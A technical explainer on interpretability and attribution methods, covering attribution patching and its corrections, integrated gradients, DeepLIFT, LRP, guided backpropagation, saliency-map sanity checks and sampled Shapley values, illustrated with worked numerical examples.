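Suppose that, as a component moves from its original activation ($t=0$) to its replacement ($t=1$), the output follows the curve $1 - e^{-3t}$. The true effect is 0.95. The slope at the start is 3, so attribution patching estimates 3. The second derivative at the start is −9, so a second-order correction subtracts 4.5 and gives −1.5, which is further from the truth and has the wrong sign. Applying the corrected estimate over five equal steps, with both derivatives recomputed at the start of each step, gives 0.88.

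The correction can also have no effect. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ bends only at its kink, $x=1$, so at $x=2$ the one-step correction adds 0 to an estimate of 0. Dividing the path into five steps gives 0.8 of the true change, but only because some of the steps start on the slope, as with integrated gradients.

Earlier corrections used the curvature of the component's own activation function, which takes less compute to calculate. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's response, which was 2 to 66 times larger. Neuron corrections based on the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

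### A score for spotting bad estimates

Since researchers can't run activation patching on everything, Zhang and Wang propose a *reliability score* that identifies which estimates need checking. It is the size of the one-step correction divided by the size of the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A high score means the estimate is likely to be wrong. L4H11's score is 1.32, far above the recommended threshold of 0.3.

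On Pythia-410M, the score detected estimates that were off by more than 50% with an AUC of 0.70, so a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the bad estimates (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (the precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones, so a low score is stronger evidence that an estimate is good than a high score is that it is bad.

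The results were much better for components with larger true effects. Zhang and Wang report an AUC above 0.97 in every quarter of components except the one with the smallest effects. They also report that on GPT-2's name task, correcting only the components flagged at a stricter threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. It is less clear how much checking the score avoids on other models, because another of their experiments on Pythia-410M flagged only 7% of components at the 0.3 threshold.

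A low score doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In the one-input network, moving from $x=0$ to $x=2$ gives an estimated change of 2, but the true change is 1. The reliability score is still 0, the best possible value, because the function has no bend at $x=0$. A sharp kink breaks the smoothness condition behind the score's theoretical guarantee, but rounding the kink slightly would satisfy the condition and leave the score close to 0.

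### Flat stretches along the path

Integrated gradients avoids saturation at the endpoint, but the path to it can also cross flat regions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one connection between components in GPT-2 on the name task. The gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifth of the straight path, and almost all the change happened in between. They used five points along the path, so some contributed almost nothing.

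The alternative, EAP-GP, bends the path to avoid flat regions. Each step follows the direction that moves the model's output fastest towards its output on the second prompt. To compare methods, the researchers kept the top 2.5% of GPT-2's 32,491 connections, replaced the activations on the rest with those from the second prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

| Method | Names | Greater-Than | Time, names |
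|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| Straight path, 5 points | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP, 5 points | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The large gain on the name task suggests that EAP-GP ranks connections better. But flat regions should add nothing to an integrated-gradients score, because the output doesn't change there. The only problem is that five points leave too few for the steep part, and using more points would also fix that.

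EAP-GP avoids flat regions but loses completeness. A true path integral multiplies each gradient by the distance covered in that step, whereas EAP-GP multiplies the plain average of the gradients by the total distance. In the one-input network, if all the points were on the slope, this method would give an average gradient of 1 and a score of 2, double the actual change. The scores may therefore be good for choosing connections, but they don't measure how much each one contributes. Using more than five steps sometimes reduced EAP-GP's performance.

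### Tests on other models

Attribution patching can work well on one model and fail on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied it to two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for instance by swapping "left" and "right", and compared each layer's estimated effect with its measured effect. The estimates were accurate for GR00T N1.7 and useless for π0.5. In four layers of π0.5, the swapped directions had a clearly negative measured effect, but attribution patching estimated it as zero or slightly positive.

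McCann compared the two kinds of patching on the six blocks of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and on five separately trained copies of a toy transformer with shared input and output weights. On three of the five copies, the estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects. McCann attributes this to training ending near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is small and mostly noise. Integrated gradients with 32 points avoided the problem, as the identity implies.

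*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) kept the single backward pass but replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining neural networks. LRP computes these coefficients by treating some nonlinear parts of the network, such as the attention weights, as constants. On GPT-2 Large, this turned a near-zero correlation into a strong one.

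| Model and components | Correlation of attribution patching with measured effects | Correlation of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, layers | 0.946 | – |
| π0.5, layers | 0.089 | – |
| Pythia-70M, six blocks | 0.05 | 0.98 (integrated gradients) |
| GPT-2 Large, outputs of MLP layers | 0.006 | 0.956 (LRP coefficients) |

The Pythia-70M figures are rough because they rest on six data points. The LRP result is more impressive but has no guarantee. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that LRP violates implementation invariance.

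*AtP* (2024) identifies two ways in which attribution patching overlooks important components. The first is saturated attention. When a head already gives one token nearly all of its attention, the gradient is close to zero, as at $x=2$ in the one-input network. The second is cancellation, where large positive and negative effects nearly offset each other, so a small error in either changes the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that gradient-based scores for GPT-2's connections vary more from prompt to prompt, relative to their average size, than the effects they estimate. Some of a component's apparent inconsistency may therefore come from the scoring method.

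### Using the gap as a check

Each run of activation patching measures one component's completeness gap, and the gaps follow patterns that researchers can use to correct other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a test on GPT-2, and that many of the gaps on a given prompt had the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, measures a representative sample of components exactly and adds the sample's median gap to every unmeasured estimate. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

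On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. But the sample has to be representative. Taking the median gap from the components with the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the error on two of three tasks. Reusing gaps from earlier prompts is also risky. It cut the error in average effects by at least 75% on factual completion but raised it by 52% on the name task with Qwen2.5-7B.

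For scores on the input features, finding the total gap between the scores' sum and the change in output takes much less computation. It requires only the model's outputs on the input and the baseline, however many features there are. In the one-input network, the scores total 0 but the output changed by 1, so the check reveals the failure. If a method is meant to satisfy completeness, a large gap proves there was a calculation error, often caused by using too few points.

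A gap of zero doesn't prove that the scores are correct, because errors can cancel. Consider $f(x,y) = \min(x,1) + y^2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). Each term contributes 1 to the output of 2. The gradient at the input is 0 for $x$ and 2 for $y$, so multiplying gradient by input gives scores of 0 and 2, which add up to the correct total although each should be 1.

The same check doesn't work on activation-patching effects. Activation patching measures the effect of one component at a time, so the effects needn't add up to the total change even when every measurement is exact.

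All the methods in this section need access to the network's interior. Integrated gradients requires gradients, and patching also requires reading and overwriting activations during a run. Researchers can do this with models whose weights are public, but people who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot. They could estimate each gradient by changing one input slightly at a time, but this takes an extra query for every feature at every point on the path, and words can't be changed by small amounts. However, if a lender provides the scores and names the baseline, an applicant can use two queries to check whether the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the application and the baseline.

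## Image heatmaps that do not follow the network

Researchers usually display an attribution for an image as a *heatmap*, or saliency map, in which each pixel's colour represents its score. Many heatmap methods work backwards through the network from the output to the pixels, as the gradient does, but apply their own rules at each layer. These rules can make a heatmap change even though the network still computes the same function, or leave it unchanged after many of the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

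### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, the two formulas agree term by term. If $x_1$ is less than 1, neither outer ReLU receives a positive number, so both networks output 0. The networks therefore compute the same function. Their output is 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

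DeepLIFT (2017) was designed to handle saturation. It runs the network on the input and the baseline, then uses each ReLU's average slope between the two runs, which is the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. On the saturated one-input network $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, this gives a slope of 1/2 and the correct score of 1. However, DeepLIFT gives different scores for $f$ and $g$.

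| Step | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the ReLU for $x_1$ | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Slope at the ReLU for $x_2$ | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Slope at the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| **Score of $x_1$** | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| **Score of $x_2$** | −1 × 1 × 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem. In each network, one ReLU blocks one unit of change. The outer ReLU does this in $f$ after the two features are combined, which halves both scores, while in $g$ the ReLU applied to $x_1$ does it, which reduces only the score for $x_1$. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, because along the straight path both outputs stay at 0 for the first half and then have a gradient of (1, −1).

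Ordinary gradients follow the chain rule, so multiplying slopes layer by layer gives the slope of the whole function, however the layers are arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues say DeepLIFT fails because average slopes don't follow this rule. But the inequality they use to support this claim is incorrect. It describes a chain of single numbers, where average slopes do multiply correctly because the intermediate difference cancels. The rule fails for average slopes only where a unit combines several features, as the outer ReLU does here.

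Smaller steps reduce the problem. Sarpong and Commey note that this version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the steps shrink. For these two networks, three equal steps from the baseline to the input are enough to give both the same totals, (1.5, −0.5), when DeepLIFT scores each step separately.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the input. Whether it breaks implementation invariance here depends on how it treats the constant −1. If LRP divides everything among the features, it gives the same two sets of scores as DeepLIFT and breaks invariance. If the constant also receives a share, LRP reduces to gradient times input, which gives (3, −1) for both networks. Those scores sum to 2, but the output changed by 1.

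*Guided backpropagation* computes the gradient but sets negative signals to zero whenever they pass back through a ReLU. In both networks, $x_2$ can only lower the output, so the signal that reaches its ReLU is never positive and $x_2$ always scores 0. Yet with $x_1=3$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the zero score violates sensitivity. Guided backpropagation also violates implementation invariance. At $x=1$, it gives $x$ a score of −1 when the function $-x$ is computed directly, but 0 when the same function is computed as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

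### Adding a constant to every pixel

A program can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether this choice affects heatmaps. They added a constant $m$ to every input and cancelled it in the first layer by changing the bias from $b$ to $b-wm$:

$$w(x+m)+(b-wm)=wx+b.$$

Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the predictions cannot change.

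Suppose a model has one pixel and one weight and outputs $2x$. If we subtract 1 from the pixel, a second model that outputs $2x+2$ gives the same results. A white pixel has a value of 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, and both output 2.

| Score of a white pixel | Old coding, $x=1$ | New coding, $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2 | 0 |
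| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2 | 2 |

In the new coding, 0 means white instead of black. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 therefore compares the white pixel with white and correctly finds no difference. It no longer measures the effect of the pixel being white rather than black.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the same test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a three-layer network that classified 98.3% of digits correctly under either coding. Gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline produced different heatmaps for the two codings. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, and integrated gradients with a black baseline produced the same heatmaps for both. The black baseline was an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the data, so it changed by the same amount as the data when a single number was added to every pixel.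 When the researchers added a checkerboard pattern instead, integrated gradients with the black baseline also failed, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap.

They also worked backwards from a heatmap of their choice. Gradient times input will equal a target picture $\hat s$ if the shift is

$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\partial f/\partial x}-x.$$

When Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target, the explanation of a digit visibly contained a cat, even after they limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit remained readable. A person would notice the cat, but the researchers point out that a similar manipulation of an audio or language model would be much harder to spot.

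For integrated gradients, the problem is the baseline. Adding the same pattern to the baseline as to the input leaves the difference $x-x'$ unchanged, and the path runs through the same images in their new coding, so the scores can't change. Gradient times input and LRP have no adjustable baseline because their formulas fix the reference at zero. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data, which would undo a known shift but not every possible transformation.

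They call their requirement *input invariance*. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because the shifted network gives the original's output on a shifted input, $f_2(x+m)=f_1(x)$. A method can satisfy either requirement without satisfying the other.

| Method | Same function, different network | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same scores | Same scores |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | Same scores | Scores can change |
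| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the data | Same scores | Same scores |
| DeepLIFT, baseline 0 | Scores can change | Scores can change |
| Guided backpropagation | Scores can change | Same scores |

A baseline can mislead even when nobody shifts the data. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, so with a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, including the pixels of a black cat. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but warn that this isn't enough. Someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and those changes would then show up in the explanation of an elephant image. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal. Both a black image and an image of random noise meet that condition, so it still leaves more than one possible baseline.

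### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, looked for heatmaps that stay the same when they should change. They took a trained network and replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the first, recomputing the heatmap after each step. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others trained. In a separate test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network classifies new images no better than chance, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

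One of the networks was Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, which they randomized in 17 stages. Another was an Inception v4 network that estimated children's bone age from X-rays. The rest were small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. To compare heatmaps, they used:

- the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs;
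- SSIM, an index of structural similarity that compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical;
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two heatmaps.

A real heatmap and a random one scored within 0.005 of zero on every measure.

The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's heatmap by Grad-CAM's. On the bone-age network, randomizing every weight left guided backpropagation's heatmap virtually unchanged. A programming error may explain part of this result. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed a bug in the code that kept these heatmaps identical when the early layers were randomized. But when they tested a corrected version on VGG-16, another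 image classifier, guided backpropagation still didn't respond to randomizing the last layer.

Whether integrated gradients passes the randomization check depends on whether the signs of its attributions are kept. It failed when Adebayo and colleagues discarded them, but *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites later work in which it passed with the signs kept. The effect can be large. If a white digit covers a fifth of a black image, and the image is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random gradients, both products are zero on the black pixels. Although the products have nothing in common except the digit, their rank correlation is about 0.98 when the signs are discarded, compared with 0 when they are kept.

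Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using any model. The outlines often coincide with what a person expects to matter, so the heatmap looks convincing. But a heatmap of edges doesn't prove that a method ignores the network. The researchers show that even the plain gradient highlights edges on a network with a single random 3 × 3 filter. In a uniform area, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so the gradient changes only where the image does. In this case, the edges correctly show what the network responds to.

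### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation on a simple convolutional network with random weights approximately returns the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

The first layer of such a network applies many small filters to each patch of the image. A filter $w$ is active on a patch $y$ if $w\cdot y>0$, which is true of about half of all random filters. The gradient adds up the active filters, each multiplied by a weight from the next layer. About half of those weights are negative, so the sum averages out to noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, and what remains is a sum of active filters with positive weights. Each active filter points at least slightly in the direction of the patch, and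 their other components cancel. If the filter weights have standard deviation $c$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\bigr]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The method redraws every patch as an average, and the overlapping patches form the image. This average has the same length for every patch, so faint patches come out as strong as bright ones.

This works only if the patches are small. With filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, around 1,000 are enough to keep the error below 0.1. If every unit is connected to every pixel, the patch is the whole image, and Nie and colleagues got only noise from a network of this kind with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, the picture was less recognizable than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

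Training changes which patches remain in the heatmap. The first layer of a trained network responds mainly to edges, and later convolutional layers filter out more patches, so the heatmap shows a cleaned-up version of the object. In VGG-16, this filtering hardly depended on the class. Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photo of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient heatmap changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation heatmap stayed almost the same.

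### Heatmaps that lose track of the class

Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods also ignore the later layers, for a different reason. These include a popular version of LRP that passes scores back only in proportion to positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and as these multiplications accumulate, the result depends less and less on the starting scores.

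Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its score to one unit in the layer below and 40% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with the whole score on one unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with it on the other.

| Layers passed | Explanation of "cat" | Explanation of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
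| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

The difference shrinks to a fifth at every layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, the product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting point into a multiple of the same heatmap. The last layer, which determines the predicted class, can then change only the heatmap's scale. On VGG-16, this version of LRP gave nearly identical explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Even in a network with six layers, explanations from random starting points were almost perfectly aligned at the input.

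Negative scores can prevent the collapse. DeepLIFT passed the test. Sixt and colleagues traced this to its rule for linear layers, which lets positive and negative scores affect each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's heatmaps collapsed too. The version of LRP that reduces to gradient times input also passed. Versions that weight negative contributions heavily enough to avoid the collapse produced noisy heatmaps. A common compromise uses the signed rule for the last layers and the positive one for the rest. With this compromise, randomizing the weights of VGG-16 brightened or dimmed whole regions of the heatmap but did not change the details within them. On the deeper ResNet-50, the compromise didn't solve the problem.

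DeepLIFT's attributions depend on a network's later layers, but they can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Passing one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a method will pass the other.

The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, where the step that discards negative signals isn't a matrix multiplication. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives one explanation for both kinds of method, without requiring non-negative matrices. It also predicts that these methods do react to new weights when the change disrupts an alignment that builds up from layer to layer.

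Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this partly because most images in the standard datasets contain one object. If a photo contains only a cat, a heatmap that always outlines the main object looks like a good explanation of "cat". A photo with both a cat and a dog is a better test. Anyone with access to the network can generate an explanation for each class and compare the two, without randomizing anything.

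### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the same feature of the datasets distorts the randomization test. On MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the image. A random network may well respond to it, and a correct heatmap for the trained network highlights it too. The heatmaps for the two networks would then be similar even if the method were perfect.

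Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct heatmap is known and differs from what a random network would produce. In one, each image paired two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. They trained a network on these pairs to 77% accuracy. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photo for the trained network, but highlighted both photos for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the gradient over guided backpropagation.

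This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on the network to some extent, though it rests on example images instead of similarity scores. It is consistent with the findings on later layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differed throughout, and Nie and colleagues had already found that the early trained layers determine which parts of the image guided backpropagation keeps. A network trained on pairs can learn to filter out baboons in those layers. The heatmap would then be correct for this task but still fail to distinguish two classes that share early layers.

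Binder and colleagues make a more general case against using the test to rank methods. One objection concerns SSIM, which for two heatmap patches $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect result while explaining nothing. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an unearned advantage over smoother methods.

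The other objection is that the heatmap *should* stay partly the same when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so a method that obeys the null-feature axiom must give that pixel a score of zero before and after the randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that LRP still highlighted the outline of a fish, and that grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant. They also randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has *skip connections* that carry signals past a layer unchanged. Its outputs for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong.

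They also found that the ranking reverses under another kind of test, in which they replaced patches of an image with blurred copies in the order given by each heatmap. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the output much better than the gradient or integrated gradients did. However, this comparison may favour heatmaps of edges, because blurring removes edges.

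These objections show that a lower similarity score doesn't make one method better than another, but they don't justify a method that gives the same heatmap for a cat and a dog. That comparison uses an unaltered network whose two outputs differ, and noise would make the heatmaps less similar.

### Revised tests and recent results

In response, Gupta and Arora (2019) modified existing methods to compute a heatmap for every possible label and let the labels compete for each pixel, which helped the methods pass the tests. Noise also passes, so a better test result doesn't by itself mean a better explanation.

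In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) instead developed two new versions of the test. One averages heatmaps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so noisy methods lose some of their advantage. The other randomizes the whole network and measures how much the heatmap's complexity rises, instead of comparing heatmaps. This avoids both of Binder and colleagues' objections. Pure noise is already as complex as it can be, so its complexity doesn't rise, and no trained lower layers remain to keep the heatmap similar. Hedström and colleagues report that both versions are more reliable than the original.

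Recent papers still use the original test, often with some of these criticisms in mind. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes networks in stages and compares heatmaps on 565 images, but leaves out SSIM. It reports that after full randomization, the output of ResNet-50 no longer depended on the image patches that LIME and Kernel SHAP switch on and off, so both methods returned a blank map, which counts as a similarity of 0. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 to test a new version of LRP that splits the network at a chosen layer. The heatmaps changed most when the split was at layer 26 and less when it was earlier, so this version's sensitivity to the final layers depends on where the user splits the network.

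Researchers have run the same test on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between a trained transformer's heatmaps and those of its randomized versions. LRP coefficients closely matched measured effects on GPT-2 Large, a text transformer, which would be unlikely if the method ignored the later layers. The collapse that Sixt and colleagues proved requires a rule without negative contributions, so a transformer version of LRP that keeps the signs need not collapse.

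*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that the verdict can depend heavily on the similarity measure. It tests a vision transformer for medical images that produces its own heatmap with each prediction. After full randomization, the new heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, which looks like a clear failure, but the rank correlation of the patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. By those last two measures, almost nothing of the old heatmap remained. Integrated gradients had a lower cosine similarity, 0.628.

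Cosine similarity is high for any two heatmaps whose scores are all positive and fairly even. For example, if every score in two unrelated heatmaps is a random number between 1 and 2, their cosine similarity is about 0.96.

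## Scores computed from random answers and sampled subsets

Shapley's formula satisfies his axioms when applied to a complete table with one fixed value for every coalition. But a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a coalition may have no single value. A model with many features also has too many coalitions to evaluate, so one has to estimate the scores from a sample. Both problems add randomness to the scores, which can make a method violate an axiom that it satisfies in theory.

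### Two answers to the same question

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out how this randomness affects Shapley values.

Suppose a model suggests a diagnosis from two symptoms, fever ($F$) and cough ($C$). The value of a coalition is how closely the model's answer resembles its answer to the full list of symptoms. The scores are

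$$\phi_F=\tfrac12[v(F)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac12[v(FC)-v(C)],$$
$$\phi_C=\tfrac12[v(C)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac12[v(FC)-v(F)].$$

When we add the scores, $v(F)$ and $v(C)$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel. This leaves $v(FC)-v(\emptyset)$, as completeness requires.

If the program queries the model again each time it needs a value, the terms may not cancel. Let $v(\emptyset)=0.4$, $v(C)=0.6$ and $v(FC)=1$, and suppose the fever-only prompt returns 0.8 the first time and 0.6 the second. Fever then scores 0.4 and cough 0.3, for a total of 0.7, although the value rose by only 0.6. Completeness holds on average over many runs, but a user normally sees only one.

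Naudot and colleagues propose fixing this with a cache that stores the first answer for each coalition and reuses it. With 0.8 in both places, cough scores 0.2 and the total is 0.6. The cache also saves time, since ten features need 1,024 calls to the model instead of 10,240. However, cached scores explain only one set of answers and may make the model look less random than it is.

### An irrelevant symptom can still score

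Naudot and colleagues also prove that the null-feature axiom holds with or without a cache, but only if adding the feature leaves every *observed* value unchanged. Random answers almost never meet this condition. "Fever" and "fever, blue eyes" are different prompts, so the model answers each separately, and the two answers can differ even if eye colour has no effect on the diagnosis. The score for blue eyes is then a weighted sum of random differences, and it can be positive or negative. The symmetry axiom has the same limitation.

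Caching doesn't reduce this noise, because each coalition appears only once in a single feature's score. If every coalition's value varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score of an irrelevant feature among ten has standard deviation $0.22\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and scores that total 0.5, the average score is 0.05, and an irrelevant symptom's score would typically be about 0.02 from zero.

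Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise. With ten features, 91% of the variance comes from 22 of the 1,024 coalitions: the empty one, the full one, and those with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent. Drawing ten answers for each of these would more than halve the noise and require about 200 extra calls. Storing the averages in the cache preserves completeness.

In a small experiment in *llmSHAP*, Naudot and colleagues gave gpt-4.1-mini, at a temperature of 0.2, lists of four to ten symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. They used cosine similarity to compare three methods that need less computation with the uncached Shapley values. The cached scores stayed closest as the number of symptoms changed, and leave-one-out scores fluctuated most. But the uncached values used as the standard were themselves random, and cosine similarity ignores the overall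 size of the scores, so it can't detect a failure of completeness. The experiment used a single model, and the running times came from two runs for each number of symptoms.

### How Kernel SHAP chooses coalitions

Even when the model always gives the same answer, most methods evaluate only a sample of the coalitions. With $v$ as the change from the baseline, Kernel SHAP's regression finds the scores that minimize

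$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\subsetneq N}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

under the constraint that the scores add up to $v(N)$. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe the sampling version. It draws coalitions with probability proportional to $\mu(S)$ and fits the regression to those alone. Very small and very large coalitions come up most often. With ten features, about 20% of the draws contain a single feature and only 7% contain five.

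Suppose a lender requires a steady income and low debt, and ignores the postcode. The correct scores are 1/2 for income, 1/2 for debt and 0 for postcode. The table shows the scores the regression produces for three choices of coalitions.

| Coalitions in the regression | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income; debt; income and postcode | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income; debt and postcode; debt; income and postcode | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
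| All six | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the first row, the three sampled coalitions all have a value of 0, and the regression gives income's credit to the postcode. The constraint still forces the scores to add up to 1, so checking completeness cannot show whether Kernel SHAP has used enough samples.

A real run would avoid this mistake. *RelShap* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP evaluates every coalition if the evaluation budget is large enough, so its scores for a ten-feature model have no sampling error once the user permits 1,022 evaluations besides those of the empty and full coalitions.

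The second row uses *paired sampling*, proposed by Covert and Lee, which samples each coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that paired Kernel SHAP is exact if the model has no joint effects among more than two features and the sample contains enough different pairs. The lender's rule has no such effects, but it would have one if the lender also required a clean repayment record. With two pairs, one built from income alone and the other from debt alone, paired Kernel SHAP would then give 1/2 to income, 1/2 to debt and 0 to the record, when each should get 1/3.

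### Which axioms survive sampling

Permutation sampling, another common estimator, adds the features one at a time in random orders. Within each order, the effects add up to the full change in output, and an unused feature adds exactly zero. The estimators compare as follows for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input.

| Estimator | Completeness | Null feature | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
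| Permutation sampling | Exact | Exact | On average |
| A separate random sample for each feature | On average | Exact | On average |
| Kernel SHAP | Exact | Only as samples increase | On average |
| Unbiased Kernel SHAP | Exact | On average | On average |

Linearity holds exactly in every row if the models share the same random sample, but an option in the SHAP library that pushes small scores to zero breaks it.

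The last row is an unbiased variant by Covert and Lee, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true scores. Ordinary Kernel SHAP lacks that guarantee, but its scores vary much less between runs. The unbiased version needed about 30 times as many samples for the same accuracy on census data, and over 1,200 times as many on German credit data. In 250 runs on one census prediction, nearly all of Kernel SHAP's error was random variation. The unbiased version can therefore be a poor choice for someone who will run it only once.

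Permutation sampling has a further advantage when a model is a sum of separate parts. In a five-feature example by Mayer and Wüthrich, the first two features never interacted with the other three. One random order and its reverse gave the first feature's exact score, −0.8153, while Kernel SHAP with 100 paired samples gave −0.8593. The same two orders gave the correct total for the other three features but divided it badly among them, scoring one 1.48 instead of 0.60.

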